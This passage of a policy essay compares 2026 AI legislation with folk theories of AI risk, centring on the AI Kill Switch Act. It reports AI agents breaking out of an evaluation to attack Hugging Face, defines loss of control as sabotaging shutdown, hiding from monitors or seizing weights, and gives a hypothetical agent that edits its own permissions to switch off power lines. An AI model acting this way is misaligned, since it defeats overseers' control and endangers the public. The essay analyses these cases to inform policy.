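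Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what effect a representative panel of Americans expected AI to have over the next ten years. The University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 panel members in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July.

| Area | Expected a negative effect | Expected a positive effect | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | Summer |
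| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | Summer |
| Jobs | 58% | 12% | Summer |
| Accuracy of online news | 51% | 12% | Summer |
| Mental health | 48% | 17% | Spring |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% | Spring |

Neither survey included a question about loss of control, so the results can't show where it would have ranked. They do confirm that children and jobs are near the top of people's concerns about the ordinary effects of AI.

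Legislatures' priorities only partly match this list. State legislators' support for a privacy law fits the public's biggest worry. But Jacobson and colleagues found only five state laws regulating AI enacted between 2019 and 2022, which covered pretrial release, hiring, insurance and facial recognition. In the podcast episode *Making AI policy*, Grossmann says that the researcher Heonuk Ha sorted congressional AI bills by theme and found clusters ranging from innovation and security to data governance and health care. Much of this legislation promotes AI or governs its use in an existing field, and legislators who specialise in health write health bills regardless of which risks the public ranks first.

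By September 2026 the mismatch had grown, and in an unexpected direction. The AI proposals that drew the most attention in Congress were about machines that might escape control, a concern that most closely resembled the theme that had moved people least.

### From the July break-in to the midterms

Some senators were working on AI legislation before most of the public heard about rogue agents. In late July, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said he had been preparing a bill "for quite a while". Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, later said he was working on it with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and that it would cover "catastrophic risks".

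TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of the three companies in August, telling them to pause AI development or face action in the Senate. It also reports that he complained that bad news about them was arriving almost daily.

The wider reaction came in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and warned that AI could become "smart enough to kill us". Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, agreed, writing on the social network X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

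According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), more lawmakers responded to a warning from critics of AI companies than to earlier warnings from company staff, including some lawmakers who had seldom taken part in debates on AI. Democrats led the response, but several Republicans joined them. Nathaniel Moran of Texas wrote that Congress could not ignore AI, and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same week.

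In a video quoted in Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become 'Monster on the Loose'* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, contrasts AI with the internet, which had no autonomy, and with nuclear weapons, which could not decide to drop themselves. With AI, he says, "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is on the loose." A close variant had already appeared on 14 September as the headline of Hale (2026), *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*.

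This is the Frankenstein view in a legislator's own words, including a machine that makes its own decisions. But Mary Shelley's Victor tells nobody about his creature until it is too late, while Gallego's Dr. Frankenstein is warning people, and the senator believes him. Gallego cited Coxon and Hubinger by name. His fear rests on what AI's makers said, so his words are better evidence of an elite cue than of a belief he already shared with Arizona's voters.

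The cue also changed as it was reported. According to Blog for Arizona, Hubinger said that the industry believes there is more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes that figure as Hubinger's personal estimate and adds that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk.

Legislators evidently do not need the Frankenstein view to make AI safety a priority, since other senators wanted action just as urgently without it. Raphael Warnock (2026), a Georgia Democrat, asked Congress to hold companies accountable for "the safety of their products". In November Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, compared AI companies to firms that dump chemicals in the water and hope nobody gets hurt. Both held the companies responsible, much as Latour blames Victor for neglect.

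On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI systems. They cited incidents involving swarms of rogue agents, which they wrote had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do to computer networks. The bill already existed, as did several others that sponsors now revived. The warnings and incidents mainly gave these legislators a better chance of persuading colleagues to share a priority they already had.

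Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week election recess. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them.

Trump meant the question as a reason for disbelief, but some on the left also distrusted the companies' motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that finances, not safety, might explain their interest in slowing down. They would prefer that the government use existing laws. If they are right, an elite cue in September also served the industry's interests. Coxon doesn't fit this account well,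 because he was leaving the industry and accused the companies rather than speaking for them.

Legislators went further during the autumn. On 23 September, lawmakers presented a bill to ban "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, and to create a federal department for AI (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Around the start of October, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and two other Democratic senators tried to force a vote on a bill for an AI safety board. Schatz said AI agents were already escaping and doing real harm (Grube 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

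By early November, Trump had softened his tone. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. His position changed less, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, 2026). The approaching election, two months of incidents and pleas from company leaders could each explain the softer tone, but his public statements don't settle which did.

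Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections that month. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are close to the themes that did best in the message test a year earlier. Many politicians seem to have campaigned on voters' main concerns while Congress was arguing about rogue machines.

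The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI probably did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election result therefore gave Democrats the power to act on AI, but it is poor evidence that voters told them to. Later in November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after the news site Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies, so the trigger was again a warning from insiders. One of the Democrats said that the red lights "couldn't be brighter" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

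### Whether opinion moved before legislators did

The two Annenberg surveys give a baseline because the second ended on 19 July, within days of the attack on Hugging Face and seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

| | February–March | June–July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats who said so | 77% | 80% |
| Republicans who said so | 53% | 58% |
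| AI will have a negative effect on the country | 42% | 39% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

The rise from 65% to 68% in the share of Americans who wanted more regulation could be due to chance. Because 1,241 people took part in both surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center could also measure how individuals changed their answers, and that shift was not clearly different from zero either. Two-thirds of Americans already wanted more regulation in the spring, when Congress was doing little about it. Public demand had hardly changed for months, so it cannot by itself explain why so many legislators spoke up in one week of September.

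Public opinion may have made speaking up safer. Most Republican voters thought the government had done too little, so a Republican who called for AI rules in September was not defying them. Johnson and Trump went against that majority. Their resistance fits party or industry interest better than it fits voters' views, though they could reply that people who want more regulation in general may not want a particular bill.

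Opinion did move sharply on one subject, data centres, which people can see being built near their homes. Opposition rose by 12 points in about four months, long before the September warnings. On this issue, voters may well have led the politicians who then campaigned on electricity bills. But a dislike of data centres does not involve any of the three folk theories, because people can object to a noisy building next door without having a view about what goes on inside the computers.

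This record has a gap between 19 July and the second week of September. News of the July attack and the incidents that followed could have frightened voters in August, and legislators could have noticed. To rule this out, we would need a pollster to have asked the same people the same questions in August and again after Coxon resigned, including at least one about machines escaping control. The Annenberg surveys can't rule it out, and a poll from October alone would not help much, because by then voters had been hearing from senators for a month.

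The order of events still counts against the simplest explanation, that the public's fear of a runaway machine pushed Congress to act. Thune, Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders were at work before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have set their priorities. Interest widened suddenly right after his warning, which points to an elite cue. The incidents probably made the warning believable, because legislators had already spent weeks reading about the danger he described. Party leaders decided how far the bills went, and the House left for its recess without voting on any of them.

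## Whether each view leads legislators to a particular remedy

If folk theories influence legislation, legislators' views should predict the remedies they propose. The rule-list view should lead to codes of conduct and lists of prohibited acts, the Frankenstein view to shutdown powers or bans, and the bad-actors view to penalties for users but not duties on developers.

A law contradicts the prediction that each view leads legislators to a particular remedy if its sponsors describe the danger in terms of one view but choose another view's remedy. It also does so if they choose a view's remedy without holding that view. The main evidence of sponsors' beliefs is their public statements, which they word partly to win votes.

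### An experiment that left out the answer

The best test would be to strengthen one view in some people and see which policies they then support. The FrameWorks Institute ran the largest project that could have done this, described in its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The project involved 8,255 people in the United States, 7,867 of whom took part in three online survey experiments. The rest gave interviews, joined focus groups or answered a pilot survey.

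In the experiments, each randomly chosen group read one of 32 short messages about AI, and a control group read nothing. One message explained that biased data produces biased results, and another said that the system is "rigged" in favor of corporate profits. Participants then answered questions, including some about their support for policies such as letting people sue companies whose AI harms them, requiring independent audits and creating a federal commission to regulate AI.

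FrameWorks Institute did not publish the results for those policies, so readers cannot tell from this project which message raised support for which law. The institute's methods supplement reports only effects on how people understand AI.

| Message | Belief | Change from control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI echoes the biases of society | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8%, not significant |
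| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6%, marginal |
| People are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI does not need humans | −4.4% and −6.2%, one of them marginal |

No published change was larger than about 7%. The supplement does not describe any correction for testing 32 messages on several outcomes each. The missing results would have been of limited use here anyway, because the list of policies did not include a penalty for users or a power to shut a system down. A separate question covered halting AI development until an independent assessment was complete.

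The interviews are more suggestive. People who had heard that AI amplifies bias proposed more government regulation, training for programmers, lessons for users, and notices on AI that relies on biased information. Those who had heard that powerful people control AI proposed making data more transparent and regulating the industry. The FrameWorks Institute argues that people who blame "bad actors" tend to "underestimate the need for government regulation". This claim is close to the prediction about the bad-actors view, but the brief gives no figure to support it.

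Some participants at first expressed the Frankenstein view, saying that AI thinks for itself and might take over. They seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness, and began to talk about it as something people control. FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it wants people to pay attention to bias. It does not report whether these participants became less willing to support a ban or an off switch.

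### Polls on off switches and bans

A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that 86% of American voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported this.

Support for bans is lower but still substantial. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% a ban on sentient AI. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI at present. That figure combines people who thought it should never be developed with people who would accept it once it was proven safe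 and controllable.

Far more Americans want an off switch than appear to hold the Frankenstein view. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's survey, only 29% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI. Someone with the rule-list view can see an off switch as one more rule, and someone with the bad-actors view may want it to stop a criminal from using the AI. Many others probably just think that a machine should have an off switch, as a lawnmower does. A legislator who cites the 86% therefore has good evidence that the remedy is popular, but little evidence of why people want it.

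### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that closely matches the remedy expected from the Frankenstein view. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do these things.

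The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary may issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
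- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines separately

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail so that its makers can find the weaknesses before others do.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. An order from the Secretary would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, so a company that had just met the revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue from the system in 25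 days. Other violations would cost up to $2 million a day.

Lieu's case for the bill is close to the Frankenstein view. He warned that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention", as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Moran's case is nearer to Latour's reading of *Frankenstein*, in which the maker's duty is to look after the creature. He said that AI should keep advancing and that "stewardship" means keeping the ability to control what we build.

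The bill's other supporters had still more varied reasons for backing it. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, called it a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute mentioned chemical and biological weapons, as well as models that try to avoid shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that companies with good controls would sell more AI, since "brakes are the reason cars go fast".

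The bill's sponsors chose their remedy before the break-in at Hugging Face became public, and later used the attack to argue for it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

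An earlier event may have influenced the bill more. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In an opinion article, Lieu argued that the government had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that offered no steps between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The fear was that people would use the models for hacking. If this event influenced the bill, a concern about misuse helped produce the remedy that the Frankenstein view predicts.

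### Objections to the switch

Some critics attacked the bill by linking it to fiction. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, jokes that the government could also use the switch against robots that travel through time to kill John Connor, the hero of the *Terminator* films. The Frankenstein view can evidently make a remedy less credible, at least to people who regard it as something from a film. Charles's headline also warns of shutdowns "on a whim", although the bill requires an incident, consultation with two other senior officials and a report to Congress. A company would still have to obey a shutdown order before contesting it.

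CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* makes a more technical objection, that a mandatory off switch would give attackers a target. It compares the switch to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way in. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The article also argues that foreign governments would avoid AI that Washington can turn off.

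The comparison is imperfect, as the article partly acknowledges. The Clipper chip put people's secrets at risk, while the risk with an off switch is losing access to a service. AI companies can already stop models on their own servers, so the bill would often require an ability they have. The danger is greater where AI helps run banks or power grids, because an attacker who reached the switch could stop them all at once. The bill directs the Secretary to consider this risk and the use of backup systems when writing the rules, but it does not require a backup.

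CyberScoop's point about the exclusion for testing is stronger. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also notes that the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify for a shutdown order, because it began in an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being "structured" once the agents got out, but the bill leaves this unclear.

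The June case would probably not qualify either. Researchers had found a way round a model's safeguards, but no incident on the bill's list had followed, and the Secretary can issue an order only after one has occurred. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to both cases.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before new members took their seats in January.

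### Three cases under the loss-of-control definition

Suppose a company sells a model that meets the bill's thresholds, and three things go wrong outside any test.

1. An electricity company uses the model as an agent to schedule repairs and forbids it to touch the controls of the substations. The agent works out that it could finish sooner by switching off power lines itself. It edits the file that lists its permissions and starts switching.
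2. A criminal opens an account, gets round the safeguards and has the model break into a hospital's records so that he can demand a ransom. The model does exactly what he asks.
3. A state agency uses the model to pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent. The model learned from past investigations, which focused on disabled people, so it wrongly flags them twice as often as others. The agency stops their payments.

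The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". Its four examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

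The repair agent is almost certainly covered, since it matches the first two examples. But the electricity company did intend the agent's final goal, which was to finish the repairs, so a strict reader could say that the agent pursued the right goal by forbidden means. The examples make this reading unlikely to succeed, but the weakness matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass the test that OpenAI had given them. The definition describes a machine with purposes of its own, which is closer to the Frankenstein view than to what investigators found.

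The criminal's case is hard to classify because the bill does not define "operator", though it refers elsewhere to an "operator or user", which suggests that they are different people. If the criminal is only a user, neither the developer nor the operator intended the break-in, and an ordinary crime could count as loss of control. If he has built his own attack program around the model, he may be the operator, in which case the system is pursuing a goal that its operator intended. Whether the government could issue an order might therefore depend on how he connected to the model. In either case, the company would need to be able to suspend his account, because the bill requires this for users who pose a risk of breaking the law.

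The benefits system pursues the goal the agency gave it and does not evade anyone, so it is not a loss-of-control scenario. It might still qualify under the bill because of the damage it does. If 20,000 people each lost $6,000, the total would be $120 million, above the bill's threshold of $100 million. The government would also have to show that the conduct was unintended and that lost benefits count as economic damage. Even if it showed both, a shutdown would prevent further wrongful flags but would not repay the people who had already lost benefits.

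The definition clearly covers the case that would most worry someone with the Frankenstein view. It may or may not cover the bad actor, and it leaves out biased decisions unless they become very expensive.

### When anyone can download the model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help. Some companies publish their weights, while others keep them secret and sell access to their models over the internet.

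A shutdown order can be very effective if a model's weights are secret and the company still controls its servers, because stopping the servers cuts off every customer, including any criminals. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives hacking by "advanced closed-weight models" as its example, and these are the models a shutdown order works best on.

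Once the weights are public, the company can close its own service, take down the download page, warn known users and stop publishing improvements, but it cannot delete copies on other people's computers. For example, the hacking program ARTEX kept spreading after GitHub removed it. A large model needs far more computing power than such a program, so many casual users would be unable to run it, but a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government still could.

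An order could also apply to companies that run a published model and sell access to it, since the bill covers those that earn enough from doing so. Such an order could make the model harder and more expensive to use.

The bill might not cover the original developer at all. It applies to companies that offer a system through an interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and a download may not count as one. A company that gives its weights away may also earn less than $500 million from them. When updating these definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies release weights, so the government could close the legal gap, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

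A model could also become uncontrollable in this way without its developer publishing anything. If an agent obtained its own weights and copied them to computers elsewhere, the company could not switch those copies off. The bill rightly counts unauthorised access to the weights as loss of control, even before any copying. But the company would have 15 days to report the access, long enough for a copy to spread, and the Secretary could act sooner only if they learned of it some other way.

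### California's vetoed switch

In August 2024, the California legislature passed a bill that would have required an off switch for some AI models. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and would later have needed outside audits. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused serious harm.

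Unlike the federal bill, SB 1047 did not give officials emergency power to order a shutdown. It also limited the full shutdown to copies of a model that the developer controlled, after supporters of open models objected that nobody could switch off a model that others had downloaded.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent harms including mass deaths from biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and comparable damage by a model acting with little human supervision. Most of these harms would start with a malicious person, yet the bill placed its duties on developers and required an off switch. This contradicts the prediction that people who worry about misuse will focus on punishing users, though the bill's approach makes sense for attacks so deadly that punishment would come too late.

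Opponents, including Andreessen Horowitz, said that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and discourage developers from publishing them. Governor Gavin Newsom gave different reasons for vetoing it in September 2024. He argued that it covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. CyberScoop makes a similar complaint about the federal bill's thresholds.

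A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, their own written rules for managing severe risks, and to report serious incidents. It contains no shutdown requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus on such frameworks among governments that regulate the most advanced AI.

Wiener was concerned about much the same dangers in both years, but in 2025 he chose a remedy closer to the rule-list view. The simplest explanation is that the governor had rejected the stronger remedy. A legislator's choice of remedy may depend less on their theory of AI than on what they expect to become law.

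### A stop button in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires an off switch for high-risk systems but doesn't justify it with a fear that machines will rebel. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able, where appropriate, to ignore or reverse its output and to stop the system safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

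The duty to provide an off switch applies from the start, not only after an incident. Its stated purpose in the Act is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. European law already required emergency stops on most industrial machines, without assuming that the machines might rebel. Legislators therefore don't need the Frankenstein view to require an off switch for AI.

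The Act also covers the benefits system, which the American bill's loss-of-control definition would not cover. It generally classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who receives essential benefits, regardless of what the computing power cost. An official should therefore be able to overrule a wrongful flag or stop the system.

A person who has the button may not press it at the right time. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also warned that such policies can make a faulty system look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. In the benefits case, an official who sees one claim at a time would have trouble noticing that disabled people as a group were doing worse. The Act requires developers to help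 users stay alert to the danger of trusting a system too much, but being alert to it would not show the official the pattern across claims.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders' September 2026 bill to ban superintelligence goes further than an off switch because it would apply before anyone has built the machine, rather than after an incident. The ban matches the reading of *Frankenstein* in which the maker's fault was overreach. Both remedies are meant to prevent loss of control, but their supporters can be far apart, as Moran's remark that AI should keep advancing shows.

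The case for a ban is strongest if a system could resist its makers from the day they switch it on, because a shutdown power would then be useless. But legislators would struggle to define the banned system before it exists. They could use a threshold of computing power, as SB 1047 did, but developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. They could instead ban particular abilities, but inspectors might discover a breach only after a company had built the system. An American ban would also not bind developers in other countries, an objection that people worried about competition with China will probably raise first.

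Support for a ban need not come from the Frankenstein view either. When Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, he stressed the power of billionaires and the threat to jobs. Someone who thinks AI does harm because its owners profit from it could support a ban without expecting machines to escape human control.

### Bills that blame the developer

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has supported a remedy that none of the three views predicts. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Someone harmed by a badly designed system, or by one sold without adequate warnings, could sue its developer, as could the federal and state governments. A company that deployed the system could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused it.

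That month, parents had told a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley that chatbots had encouraged their teenage children to harm or kill themselves. Hawley and Durbin blamed companies for putting a dangerous product on the market. No machine had escaped in these cases, and the users were the victims. Andreessen Horowitz's argument for prosecuting people who use AI for fraud, rather than the companies that make it, does not apply because nobody had used the chatbots to commit fraud.

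Opponents can more reasonably say that juries would have to decide what counts as a defect in a system whose answers vary, and that small companies could not afford the lawsuits. Critics of AI favor different remedies, but this one has some appeal beyond its sponsors. CyberScoop's article against the kill switch recommends clear liability rules instead. In October 2026, a House Democrat also floated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

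Hawley also sponsors the testing bill with Blumenthal, so he has not settled on one remedy. Lieu, too, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure alongside his kill switch proposal. If each view led to one remedy, we would expect individual legislators to be more consistent.

The SAFE AI Act combines several remedies. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), companies developing the most advanced AI would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. They would face civil penalties for violations, and the government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger".

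*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the later discussion draft, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a serious weakness if the danger is as urgent as the sponsors suggest.

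The sponsors' reasons differ as much as the measures. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She fears loss of control but blames the companies. Maloy wanted "clear rules" and outside checks, and Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Under the bill, states could adopt stronger protections. A bill this broad can win over people who disagree about what makes AI dangerous, so its contents are weak evidence of any one sponsor's theory.

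### Penalties for users

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), which covers US federal legislation up to December 2025. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child.

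The Senate sponsors of the Take It Down Act, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, told the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate used AI to turn ordinary photos of her into fake nudes and spread them. The case fits the bad-actors view well, since a person chose to do the harm and the software did what he wanted. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2.

The law punishes the person who publishes the image, but it also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can act against those that do not. These companies usually did not intend the harm, so the duty contradicts the prediction. It is still sensible, because imprisoning the person who published an image does not remove it from the internet. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that platforms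 would delete lawful material to be safe, and that the law did too little to deter false requests.

The law does not require the developer of an image generator to prevent it from making such pictures. A legislator who asked why the tool could make them so easily might have added that requirement.

The AI Fraud Accountability Act is a purer example of the remedy that the bad-actors view predicts. The bill, from Republicans Vern Buchanan and Tim Sheehy, would prohibit using AI or other technology to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as introduced but not passed. Critics could say that fraud is already illegal, which is Perault's usual point about new AI laws, or that scammers abroad will ignore the ban. The bill partly addresses the second objection by providing for cooperation with foreign police.

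Congress has so far found it easier to punish users than to give the government power over developers, but one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is not enough to show that legislators hold the bad-actors view. The act could also have passed because it had a sympathetic victim, dealt with a familiar kind of crime, and required little of AI developers, who might otherwise have opposed it.

### How the laws compare with the prediction

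In the table, "view" means the folk theory closest to the sponsors' public arguments, which may differ from their private beliefs. For the EU's bans and SB 53, it means only the folk theory whose remedy they most resemble.

| View | Culprit | Remedy | Law or bill | Does it fit the prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-list | Companies and authorities that use AI in unacceptable ways | List of prohibited practices | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Partly: the rules bind people, not machines |
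| Rule-list | Developers without a safety plan | Published safety frameworks | California's SB 53 | Partly: its author had first wanted an off switch |
| Frankenstein | A system that goes rogue | Shutdown power | AI Kill Switch Act | Mostly: some supporters fear misuse |
| Frankenstein | Those who build superintelligence | Ban | Sanders bill | Mostly: distrust of companies could also lead to it |
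| Frankenstein | Companies that police themselves | Outside checks, penalties and emergency stop | SAFE AI Act | **Breaks it in part**: most duties concern developers' ordinary conduct |
| Bad-actors | People who impersonate others to defraud | Ban on fraudulent impersonation | AI Fraud Accountability Act | Yes |
| Bad-actors | People who publish intimate images | Prison, and removal by platforms | TAKE IT DOWN Act | **Breaks it in part**: platforms must act too |
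| Bad-actors and Frankenstein | Attackers and unsupervised models | Developer duties and off switch | California's SB 1047 | **Breaks it**: misuse leads to duties on developers |
| None of the three | Companies that sell a defective product | Lawsuits against developers | AI LEAD Act | **Breaks it** |
| None of the three | Nobody in particular | Human oversight and stop button | EU AI Act, Article 14 | **Breaks it**: an off switch without a fear of rebellion |
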